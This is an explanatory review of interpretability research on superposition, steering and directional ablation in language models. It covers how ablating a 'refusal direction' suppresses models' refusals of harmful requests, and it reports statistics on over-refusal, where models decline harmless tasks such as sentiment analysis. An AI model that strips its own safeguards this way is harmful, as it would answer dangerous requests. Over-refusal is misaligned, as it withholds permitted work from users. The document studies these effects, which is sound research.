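# Shared activation directions for harmful and benign behaviour in language models

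## What are features, directions and superposition?

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, the network computes long lists of numbers, and many properties of a text correspond to directions in the space of those numbers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that found such directions for the sentiment of film reviews, political perspective, truthfulness and refusal, among much else. Researchers can also push the numbers along one of these directions while the model runs, which often shifts the model's behaviour accordingly.

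Safety researchers may therefore be able to suppress harmful behaviour without retraining a model, by finding the direction that drives the behaviour and removing it. This works without side effects only if nothing useful depends on the same direction. A network that fits many properties into a limited space may not keep them apart, and the geometry of that space affects what else an edit will disturb.

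### Activations and the residual stream

Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. The model holds a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token in the text, and each layer updates it. The vector at a given layer and token is an *activation*. It contains d numbers, where d is usually in the thousands.

A layer has two parts. An attention module brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each token separately. Both add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. Leaving out a normalisation step, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, do, one layer turns the activation h into a new one like this:

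u = h + Attn(h)

new h = u + MLP(u)

This running total is called the *residual stream*. Anything an early layer adds to it stays available to every later layer unless some component cancels it, so an edit at one layer also carries over to later layers.

### Reading a feature with a dot product

A *direction* is a vector v of length one in the space of activations. The dot product h·v measures how far an activation h extends along v. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and it is zero when h and v are perpendicular. If v has a 1 in one place and zeros everywhere else, h·v is the value of a single neuron, which is one coordinate of h.

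A *feature* is a property of the input, or of the coming output, that the model represents, such as "this is a request for medical advice". According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, models represent features as directions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, state it as a weighted sum:

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

Here fᵢ is the value of feature i on the current input and wᵢ is that feature's direction. If the directions have length one and are perpendicular to each other, the dot product h·wᵢ gives fᵢ.

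Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, on which all features are linear, from a weak version, on which some are. The strong version has counterexamples. Some models, for instance, represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which requires two dimensions. There is plenty of evidence for the weak version, but it concerns individual features in individual models.

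The results of a search also depend on which feature the researcher looks for. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a small model trained on move records of the board game Othello. A linear probe, a classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activation's entries, distinguished black pieces from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 99% when the researchers trained it to distinguish "mine" from "yours". The activations did encode the board linearly, but not in the terms the researchers tried first. A search for a "harmfulness" direction runs a similar risk, because the network may not compute the property that people call harmfulness.

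### More features than dimensions

A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs far more features than that. In *superposition*, a model represents more features than the space has dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in networks small enough to inspect completely.

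Their toy model takes a list x of feature values, compresses it into a shorter list h, and tries to recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction of one feature, so h is the sum of the feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes its dot product with every feature direction. The bias b adds a learned constant to each result, and ReLU then replaces negative results with zero, which makes the readout nonlinear. Each feature value in x is zero with a set probability, called the sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training reduces the squared error between x and x′, with errors on important features counting for more.

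With five features and two dimensions, the network stored more features as they became sparser. When every feature was active all the time, it gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A linear version, without the ReLU, never stored more features than it had dimensions.

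The price of this packing is *interference*, the change in the reading of one feature that another feature causes when their directions overlap. For directions of length one, the reading of feature i is

h·wᵢ = fᵢ + the sum, over every other feature j, of fⱼ(wⱼ·wᵢ)

and everything after fᵢ is interference. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions have a dot product of about 0.31 and the remaining pairs about −0.81. Suppose that one feature is active with value 1. The four inactive features then give readings of 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. A bias of −0.31 removes the positive ones too, although it also lowers the correct reading from 1 to 0.69. When several features are active at once, their errors add up and the filter may no longer catch them. High sparsity makes such inputs rare, which is why the overlap is affordable.

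*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives exact figures for a still smaller case, in which two features are stored in one dimension with opposite signs, h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature independently equals 1 with probability p and is otherwise 0. Reading the first as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h) gives the right answer unless both features are active, in which case they cancel and both look absent. At p = 0.05 this readout recovers about 95% of each feature's variance, while the best linear readout recovers half of it however rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore do badly on a feature that the network stores.

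Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that the number of linearly readable features can grow exponentially with the width of the layer, provided that few are active at once. The width needed grows roughly with the square of the number active at once. They also distinguish the direction along which a network writes a feature from the direction along which a later layer reads it. To read a feature accurately, its reading direction must be nearly perpendicular to the writing directions of the other features, though the writing directions themselves may overlap heavily.

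Superposition became popular as an explanation of *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several distinct concepts, but neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. If two features each occupy their own neuron, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, yet the directions stay perpendicular and the features do not interfere with each other. Shi and colleagues therefore use a definition from Prieto and colleagues that does not mention neurons. A set of features is in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with that of at least one other, and if a single decoder can recover all of them to a stated accuracy. Barez and colleagues point out that superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models.

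Training may favour overlap between the directions for two properties that tend to appear in the same texts, even when there is room to keep them further apart. Prieto and colleagues trained a network like the toy model to record which of 10,000 common words occur in passages of Wikipedia text. The network aligned the directions for "December" and "Christmas", which often occur together, so the presence of one word raised the reading for the other. This interference helped because the other word was usually there too. Related words formed clear clusters when the network had 200 dimensions and weaker ones when it had 800. The clusters came back when training penalised large weights.

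### Two ways of editing a direction

*Steering* adds a multiple of a direction to the activation while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push, and its sign sets whether the push goes along v or against it. *Directional ablation* removes the component of the activation that lies along v:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

Because v has length one, the new activation satisfies h′·v = 0. Steering adds the same vector for every input, whereas ablation subtracts a multiple of v that depends on the input and is zero when the activation is already perpendicular to v.

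Steering along v changes the reading of another feature, with direction w, by α(v·w), and ablating v changes it by −(h·v)(v·w). Both changes are zero if v and w are perpendicular.

A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows what happens when feature directions are not orthogonal. The direction for "medical" is w = (1, 0) and the direction for "harmful" is v = (0.6, 0.8), so v·w = 0.6. A harmless medical question produces the activation h = (2, 0). Its reading along "harmful" is h·v = 1.2, all of which is interference from "medical". Ablating v changes the activation to h′ = (1.28, −0.96), which lowers the "medical" reading from 2 to 1.28.

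The edit does not necessarily make the model's answer worse. A later layer might read "medical" along (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to v, and that reading is 2 both before and after the edit. Overlap between two directions therefore means that an edit may have a *side effect*, a change in any behaviour other than the intended one, but only a test of the model's behaviour can confirm it.

Researchers usually find v by running the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, recording the activation at the same layer and token position for each prompt, and averaging within each set. The *difference-of-means direction* is one average minus the other, scaled to length one. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compute refusal directions this way in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, using requests that a model should decline and benign requests that it should answer. The subtraction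 keeps every average difference between the two sets, including unintended ones. If the harmful prompts mention chemistry more often than the benign ones, the direction may also partly represent chemistry.

### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, without anyone naming the directions in advance. Its encoder, z = σ(Uh + b), turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, the *latents*; U and b are learned and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. A penalty or constraint during training keeps nearly all the latents at zero on any one input. The decoder, ĥ = Dz + c, rebuilds the activation, and each column of D is the direction for one latent. Researchers label a latent by looking at the texts on which it is active. They can test the label by clamping the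 latent, which means holding it at a chosen value while the model continues from the altered activation. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), as recounted by Lee and colleagues, identified a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, and raising its value steered the model's text towards the bridge. However, a latent need not match a feature that the model itself uses, and an SAE may spread one feature over several latents or miss some of its occurrences.

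### Measuring what an edit changes

Researchers who edit a model usually check its other abilities on standard tests, three of which recur in this field:

- MMLU measures knowledge and problem-solving with multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects.
- GSM8K measures arithmetic reasoning over several steps with grade-school word problems.
- XSTest measures *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests, with benign prompts that resemble harmful ones.

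If a harmful behaviour and a useful ability share a direction, a researcher can use such tests to measure how editing that direction affects each.

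## In what ways can one direction serve both harmful and benign behaviour?

Suppose that a researcher removes a direction to suppress harmful behaviour, and the model then does worse at something harmless. The drop in its score does not reveal the cause. There are at least four possibilities:

- In *packing*, the harmful and the benign feature are unrelated, but superposition has given them overlapping directions.
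- With a *shared component*, both behaviours use the same thing. Requests for a chemical weapon and questions about household cleaners both involve the vocabulary of chemistry.
- With a *contaminated estimate*, the model keeps the two features apart, but the researcher's two sets of prompts differed in topic or style as well as in harmfulness, and the estimated direction includes that difference.
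- In *disruption*, the two behaviours share nothing. The edit does damage because it pushes activations outside the range that later layers met in training.

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same model, and they need different remedies. For example, better prompts would correct a contaminated estimate but would not affect a shared component.

### A worked example

This illustration, again with invented numbers, keeps the overlap of 0.6 from the earlier medical example. Let the harmful direction be u = (1, 0) and the benign direction b = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length one, so the overlap is also the cosine of the angle between them. On a harmless input the benign feature has the value 5 and the harmful feature is absent, which gives the activation

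h = 5b = (3, 4)

The reading along u is 3, even though nothing harmful is present. A monitor with its alarm set at 2 would go off.

Ablating u sets the first coordinate to zero, so the new activation is (0, 4). Its reading along b is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, down from 5. The loss is 36%, the square of the cosine between u and b. The cosine is squared because it determines both how much of the benign activation lies along u and how much that removed part contributed to the reading along b.

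Adding 5u instead gives (8, 4), which raises the reading along b by 3, to 8. The rise would be the same if the benign feature were absent. The relative gap between the two methods' effects widens as the overlap shrinks. At a cosine of 0.1, ablation would reduce the benign feature's reading by 1%, while steering with strength 5 would shift it by 0.5, or 10%.

An overlap of 0.6 is very large for a language model. The expected squared cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions is 1/4096, so ablating one would reduce the reading of a feature along the other by about 0.02% on average. The typical cosine is about 1/64, so steering with strength 5 would shift the reading by about 0.08.

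A shortage of space does not force much more overlap than that. Shi and colleagues give the relevant limit, the Welch bound. If n directions of length one share d dimensions, and n is larger than d, then at least one pair must have a dot product, ignoring its sign, of at least

√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, this comes to about 0.016. Two-dimensional examples, including this one, therefore exaggerate how much interference packing causes. But real features are not random directions, and training may place some of them far closer together than necessary.

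### What each explanation predicts

The arithmetic above is the same whatever made the cosine 0.6, so we cannot identify the cause from the size of one side effect. But the explanations imply different things about which abilities will suffer and what would make the damage larger or smaller.

| Explanation | Size of the side effect | Abilities affected | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing | Small for each feature in a wide model; proportional to steering strength | Scattered, with no common theme | A wider model, or a new training run |
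| Shared component | Large wherever the component matters | Related ones, such as chemistry | Very little, unless the edit also spares part of the harmful behaviour |
| Contaminated estimate | Depends on the accidental difference between the prompt sets | Those that match that difference | New prompts |
| Disruption | Slight up to some strength, then steep | Most, including fluency | A weaker edit |

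The prediction about a new training run holds only if packing is arbitrary. If unrelated features share directions only because space is short, many arrangements are about equally good, and two runs should produce different ones. But the network that Prieto and colleagues trained on Wikipedia text aligned the directions for words that often occur together, so its packing was not arbitrary. Packing of that kind would produce side effects on related topics and would look much like a shared component.

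The worked example also shows why it is hard to remove a harmful direction while leaving a shared component intact. The harmful direction u equals 0.6b + 0.8c, where c = (0.8, −0.6) is perpendicular to b. Suppose that b stands for chemistry and c for the intention to hurt someone. Ablating c instead of u leaves every reading along b intact. But a purely harmful activation, 5u, then keeps 36% of its reading along u, because its chemistry component remains. This matters if the model can still produce the harmful answer from what remains.

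Adding a vector to a model's activations can disrupt benign behaviour even if the harmful and benign features don't overlap. Transformers normalise the activation before each attention module and MLP, usually by rescaling it to a standard length. If a researcher adds 5 along the third axis to the activation (3, 4, 0), its length grows from 5 to about 7.1. After rescaling, the first two coordinates are 29% smaller than they would have been without the edit, even though the added vector is perpendicular to both. This shrinkage also grows with the length of the added vector, whatever its direction. A good control is therefore to repeat the edit with a random vector of the same length. If the damage is similar, overlap between harmful and benign features did not cause it.

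Ablation never lengthens an activation, but it can still move one outside its normal range. If readings along v normally lie between 10 and 20, later layers do not normally receive an activation with a reading of zero. There is some evidence that changing scale alone can alter what a network computes. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes an experiment by the company Conjecture in which multiplying the activations of one layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 by a constant changed their meaning in later layers.

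### How prompts contaminate a direction

If activations are weighted sums of feature directions, a difference of means is a weighted sum too:

mean on harmful prompts − mean on benign prompts = Δ₁w₁ + Δ₂w₂ + … + Δₙwₙ

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and Δᵢ is the average value of that feature on the harmful prompts minus its average on the benign ones. The result points along the harmful feature's direction only if every other Δ is zero or the other features' contributions cancel out.

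In another invented example, the true directions for harmfulness and chemistry are perpendicular. The harmful prompts score 4 higher than the benign ones on harmfulness. They also score 3 higher on chemistry, because many of them ask about poisons while the benign prompts ask about cooking and travel. The difference is (4, 3), which becomes (0.8, 0.6) when scaled to length one. Its cosine with chemistry is 0.6, so ablating it removes 36% of the chemistry reading, as in the worked example, although the model keeps the two features separate. The edit also removes only 64% of the harmful feature it targets. Adding benign chemistry questions until the two sets match on chemistry would solve both problems.

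How much the quality of the estimate matters is the subject of an experiment by Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*. They built difference-of-means vectors from 38 multiple-choice datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety, in six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each vector they measured steerability, meaning how steeply the model's preference for the target answer rises with the steering strength. They then looked for a property of the activations that would predict it. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

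SNR = ‖μ‖² / (total variance within the positive set + total variance within the negative set)

where μ is the difference of means before scaling. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76, and it was still 0.74 after they controlled for the dataset or for the layer.

To find out why, they generated artificial activations, each the sum of a feature whose direction they knew and a random handful of other features. The signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with the alignment between the estimated and true directions, −0.33 with the number of other features active at once, and −0.01 with the largest overlap between any two feature directions. In this setting, a high ratio indicated an accurate estimate but was almost unrelated to how tightly the features were packed.

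Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest using such statistics to judge in advance whether a steering vector is likely to work. These statistics are less useful for finding side effects. In the artificial data, the extra features differed between the two sets only by chance. A topic that differs systematically, like the chemistry in the example above, makes μ longer, which can raise the signal-to-noise ratio even as it pulls the estimate away from the harmful feature. The experiments on real models also measured only the choice between two given answers, so they do not show what else the vectors changed.

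### Do networks pack unrelated concepts together?

Packing is the explanation closest to coincidence, and for several years many researchers assumed it was common, largely because of how neurons behave. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues remarked that neurons in large language models seemed rarely to correspond to clean features, and superposition could explain why. In late 2026 several researchers challenged both the observation and the explanation.

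In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of that evidence. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In another example, a circuit seemed to spread a car feature across a set of dog neurons. Researchers originally thought the network had stored the car feature there for later neurons to recover. According to Cammarata, no later neuron reads that combination, so nothing had been stored.

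Most of the case concerns InceptionV1, the model in which much of this research began. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements meant to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. This should not have happened if a shortage of neurons had caused them to mix unrelated things. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in the smaller versions were coarser but did not combine unrelated things. For example, a smaller version had one neuron for cars in general, where a larger one had a neuron for each of many kinds of car.

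On this account, concepts come to share a neuron because one grew out of another, which Cammarata calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron's final state might conclude that it detected two unrelated things.

For language models the evidence is more preliminary. In the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job, and presents the whole argument as a working hypothesis. By contrast, in 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons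 interpretable by its most generous measure.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many alternative MLPs, called experts. When the team set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each pass, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They then traced what drove each neuron and what later components did with its output, and grouped these roles into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one whose effects far outweighed the rest. Using short written descriptions of the neurons, a second model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The team adds that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

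Earlier in 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues also found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what a neuron contributes to the output, whereas most earlier work focused on which inputs activate it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active when the text concerns John the Ripper, a tool for cracking passwords, and also when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely.

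This neuron counts as clean by this measure because its output is a single concept. But removing that output to suppress hacking would affect a question about the Bible as well as one about cracking passwords, because both subjects share that concept even though they have nothing else in common. The 1% figure is therefore evidence that neurons rarely write unrelated concepts together, not an estimate of how often an edit will disturb unrelated subjects.

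There is also older evidence that unrelated inputs share neurons, at least in early layers. Shi and colleagues describe 2023 experiments by Gurnee and colleagues on the Pythia language models. Individual neurons distinguished a particular compound word from other word pairs that shared one of its words, but also responded to unrelated phrases. In one case, adding the activations of three such neurons isolated the compound almost perfectly. Gurnee and colleagues took this as a sign of superposition, though they did not try to show that the layer had more features than neurons.

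*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 28 November, replied to Goodfire. It applied the companion paper's test to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It measured how many of its strongest neurons each model must keep on each token for its prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed on each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary (dense) models, though by as little as 1.4 times in one of them.

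The reply also questions whether neurons in mixture-of-experts models are as selective as they look. Each neuron's strongest activations fall on unusually few distinct tokens. But in two such models, neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models comes from sorting the tokens beforehand. inneratom-ai has not yet checked the model that Tigges and colleagues used, whose router depends much less on token identity.

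Mixture-of-experts models may be favourable ones to study. Shi and colleagues note that Elhage and colleagues predicted less superposition in these models, because a model can have more dedicated neurons when only a few run on each token. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction. Cammarata reports similar results for dense models, but all the measurements published in the companion paper come from the one mixture-of-experts model.

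The reply counts how many neurons a model needs, whereas Cammarata's central claim is about why concepts share a neuron. A model could need 286,000 neurons on every token and still use each one for a single job. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% figure. For now, Cammarata's explanation is well supported in InceptionV1 and plausible in language models. If it holds in language models, arbitrary mixtures of concepts in a neuron are rare, and removing neurons should mostly harm abilities related to the target.

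### Neurons are not directions

None of this settles how feature directions overlap in the residual stream, where researchers usually steer and ablate. A neuron is one coordinate in the middle of an MLP, and it adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore describes a neuron as a steering vector that switches on only in certain contexts. Even if each neuron had exactly one meaning, the vectors they write could still overlap.

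Some overlap between directions is unavoidable. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for a single token, spread over all its layers, and they write into a residual stream with only a few thousand dimensions. Their vectors therefore cannot all be perpendicular to each other, so clean neurons do not imply separate directions. This does not prove that there are more features than dimensions, since many neurons may write nearly the same vector. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers, so neurons in different layers may well repeat each other.

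Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, makes the same distinction, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons, at least in well-trained models close to full capacity. Linsefors argues that the residual stream has more need for compression, and that compression everywhere would produce so much interference that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the compression saved. Linsefors also cites a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into separate parts and found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons. Nobody has directly measured this difference between the residual stream and the MLPs in a large model.

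Mixed neurons need not indicate crowded directions, as the rotated pair of features showed earlier. A feature may also seem mixed only because it is unfamiliar, as a reader points out in a comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. To someone who has never studied thermodynamics, a direction for entropy would seem to respond to two unrelated things, heat and the mixing of gases. Similarly, a direction that appears to combine harmful and harmless requests could represent a single property that people do not usually name.

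Overlap in the residual stream may matter more under steering than in normal use. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study connections that exist only because model components communicate through this narrow space. They call a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant to the model's behaviour or harms it. Anthropic researchers had earlier found that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens because the two features never occurred together. Steering adds a direction to the model's activations on every text, including texts where the corresponding feature would otherwise never appear. It could therefore activate connections that are harmless only because ordinary text does not use them, although the study of the tiny model does not test this.

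### One vector that steers for four tasks

All the calculations so far assume that a direction has one meaning, which gets stronger as the activation extends further along it. Hewitt (November 2026) tested that assumption in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* by trying to build vectors that violate it. The tests used common language models and ordinary steering goals, such as making the model's responses negative in tone.

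The first experiment used gradient descent to learn a single direction v and four strengths, one for each of four tasks. Adding v at any of these strengths steered the model towards the corresponding task and not the other three. A greater strength therefore does not always mean more of the same feature.

In the second experiment, Hewitt learned two vectors that each steered the model well for its own task. Adding them together steered the model towards a third task, unrelated to either, instead of producing the expected combination of both behaviours.

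Dot products cannot explain these results, because doubling the strength would only double the change in every reading, whereas the behaviours in the first experiment replaced one another. Later layers are nonlinear, so they can respond in entirely different ways to small and large pushes along the same line. The experiment also complicates the prediction about disruption, because an unusually large push could produce fluent, specific but unintended behaviour instead of general damage.

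One objection is that these vectors are unnatural, because Hewitt searched for vectors with this property and a search through thousands of dimensions can find strange ones. A difference-of-means direction or the direction of a sparse autoencoder's latent might correspond to a feature that the model really uses, and such directions might behave well at every strength.

Hewitt sees no reason to call differences of means more natural than vectors learned by gradient descent. The average of many points in a space with thousands of dimensions is an odd object too. Learned vectors also steer better while preserving the quality of the text, so it would be strange to dismiss them as less genuine. Hewitt argues that anyone who thinks naturalness matters should define it and show that the definition excludes these examples, and accepts that such a definition may exist.

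The answer only partly meets the objection. The experiments show that a language model can respond to one direction in four ways, but not how often this happens with directions estimated from harmful and benign prompts, and Hewitt agrees that the model may use some directions in a truly linear way. Still, a steering vector that leaves harmless abilities intact at one strength may affect them at another, and two vectors that are each safe alone may not be safe together, so researchers need to test the exact strength and combination they intend to use.

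## What does the refusal direction carry besides refusal?

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) traced the refusal of harmful requests to one direction in each of 13 open chat models, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They computed the direction as the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Ablating the direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests and left most of the other abilities they measured intact.

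Ablating the refusal direction changed GSM8K and MMLU scores by less than the margin of error in most of the models. If arithmetic or general knowledge depended on that direction, the scores should have dropped, so the result counts against strong entanglement between refusal and these abilities. It does not apply to amplifying refusal, which has side effects of its own.

Arditi and colleagues computed many candidate refusal directions, from different layers and token positions, and chose one partly because ablating it changed the model's other behaviour very little. They therefore showed that a refusal direction with few side effects exists, but not that refusal directions usually have few. Ablating the chosen direction also consistently lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, with drops of 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points in the largest model of each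 family. Arditi and colleagues point out that the test covers conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. If this explains the drop, it is a case of a shared component. They also say that the direction's meaning is unclear, and that it might represent something like "harm" or "danger".

### Several directions for refusal

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging. Their search rewarded a direction for inducing refusal when added and suppressing it when ablated. It also penalised any change the ablation made to the model's answers to harmless instructions.

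Ablating the directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found by optimisation lowered TruthfulQA scores less than ablating the difference-of-means directions. In Gemma 2 9B, the score was 61.1 without any edit, 52.8 after ablating the difference-of-means direction and 56.7 after ablating the optimised one. Across seven models, the optimised directions reduced the drop in score by 40% on average. Part of the original drop was therefore due to a contaminated estimate of the refusal direction. The rest remained even though the search penalised side effects, which makes a shared component more plausible for that part. Wollschläger and colleagues also report that in many models, especially the Qwen 2.5 family, most candidate difference-of-means directions had large side effects, so the choice of candidate matters a great deal.

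They then searched for cones of directions that control refusal. A cone contains every weighted sum of a few perpendicular basis directions, with no negative weights. In every model they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions in which the sampled directions influenced refusal, although the weakest directions had less effect in cones with more dimensions. Larger models in the Qwen 2.5 family supported cones with more dimensions, perhaps because their residual streams are wider.

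A five-dimensional cone need not contain five separate mechanisms, even though its basis directions are perpendicular. If a researcher ablates a direction v, the reading along a perpendicular direction u does not change at that point. But the next layer computes its output from the altered activation, so it may write more or less along u. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-of-means direction, and ablating either one weakened the reading of the other in later layers.

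They therefore propose a stricter condition, *representational independence*. Two directions u and v meet it if, at every layer considered,

cos(h, u) = cos(h with v ablated, u)

cos(h, v) = cos(h with u ablated, v)

Here "h with v ablated" is the activation after the ablation has also affected all earlier layers, so the condition covers indirect effects as well as the immediate overlap.

The team added this condition to their search and found several directions that came close to meeting it and still influenced refusal. Ablating several of them had a greater effect than ablating one, which suggests that they act on partly separate mechanisms. This evidence is limited because the search used the same target responses for every direction and enforced independence only at the last token of harmful instructions. Hewitt's experiments also showed that gradient descent can find directions with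 strange properties. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this concern by finding input text that lowered the activation along one of the new directions, which shows that the model's ordinary computation can at least change it.

Likewise, if a refusal direction and the direction of a harmless feature have a cosine similarity of zero, ablating one leaves the other intact at that layer but may still disturb it several layers later.

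### Recognising harm and refusing

A chat model usually refuses requests that it represents as harmful, so the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests may mix two features, "this request is harmful" and "I am going to refuse". Zhao, Huang and colleagues separated these features in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025). As *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) summarises the findings, models encode harmfulness mainly at the last token of the user's instruction, and refusal at the formatting tokens that follow it. Steering along the two directions affects behaviour differently.

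*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) extended the result to GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. The harmfulness direction measured at the instruction had a cosine of only 0.16 with the refusal direction measured later in the text. When Reblitz-Richardson measured both at the instruction token, the cosine was 0.977 (after rescaling each dimension to the same variance), because the two sets of prompts used to compute them overlapped. A researcher can therefore find one feature or two depending on where in the text they measure.

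If harmfulness and refusal are separate features, a model that no longer refuses may still represent a request as harmful. Editing the refusal direction could then leave other behaviour that depends on recognising harm unchanged, such as warning a user about a danger.

### Why one edit cannot cleanly fix over-refusal

Models also over-refuse in ordinary tasks. For example, a model may decline to classify the sentiment of a violent sentence, although doing so would harm nobody. Weakening the refusal direction solves this problem only if mistaken and correct refusals depend on that direction to different degrees.

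In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared wrongful refusals with refusals of harmful requests in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model ordinary tasks, such as translation and sentiment analysis, on harmless, sensitive and harmful text. In the middle layers, the activations formed clusters by task. Requests that the model wrongly refused lay inside the cluster for their task, a short distance from the requests it answered, rather than in one region with the refused harmful requests.

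The direction of that short distance varied from task to task. When the team expanded the experiment to twelve tasks and 3,725 prompts, a single direction captured 79.7% of the harmful-refusal directions for the different tasks, but only 46.9% of the over-refusal directions. The contrast was much weaker in two other models:

| Model | Harmful refusals captured by one direction | Over-refusals captured by one direction |
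|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

Harmful refusals therefore share one direction across tasks in all three models, but the finding that over-refusals don't share one is well supported only in Llama.

Maskey and colleagues then ablated the harmful-refusal direction in Llama, which reduced refusals of harmful requests from 65% to 20% and refusals of harmless requests in the over-refusal set from 55% to 25%. Steering each task separately worked better. It eliminated the mistaken refusals in the test, and the model still refused 30% of harmful requests, though that is less than half the original rate.

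The geometry explains why a single edit does badly. In the twelve-task experiment, the harmful-refusal direction and the average over-refusal direction had a cosine of 0.67 in Llama. By the cosine-squared rule from the worked example, ablating the harmful-refusal direction removes about 45% of the reading along the over-refusal direction. The rest points in different directions for different tasks. The edit also removes the whole reading along the harmful-refusal direction, which correct refusals share.

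In Gemma the cosine was 0.90, so a single edit would remove about 81% of the reading along the average over-refusal direction. But the two kinds of refusal are so close together in Gemma that the edit can hardly reduce over-refusal without also reducing correct refusal. A global edit is also imprecise in Llama, where it misses much of the over-refusal. Using better prompts to estimate the directions would not solve either problem, since both would remain even if the researchers knew the directions exactly.

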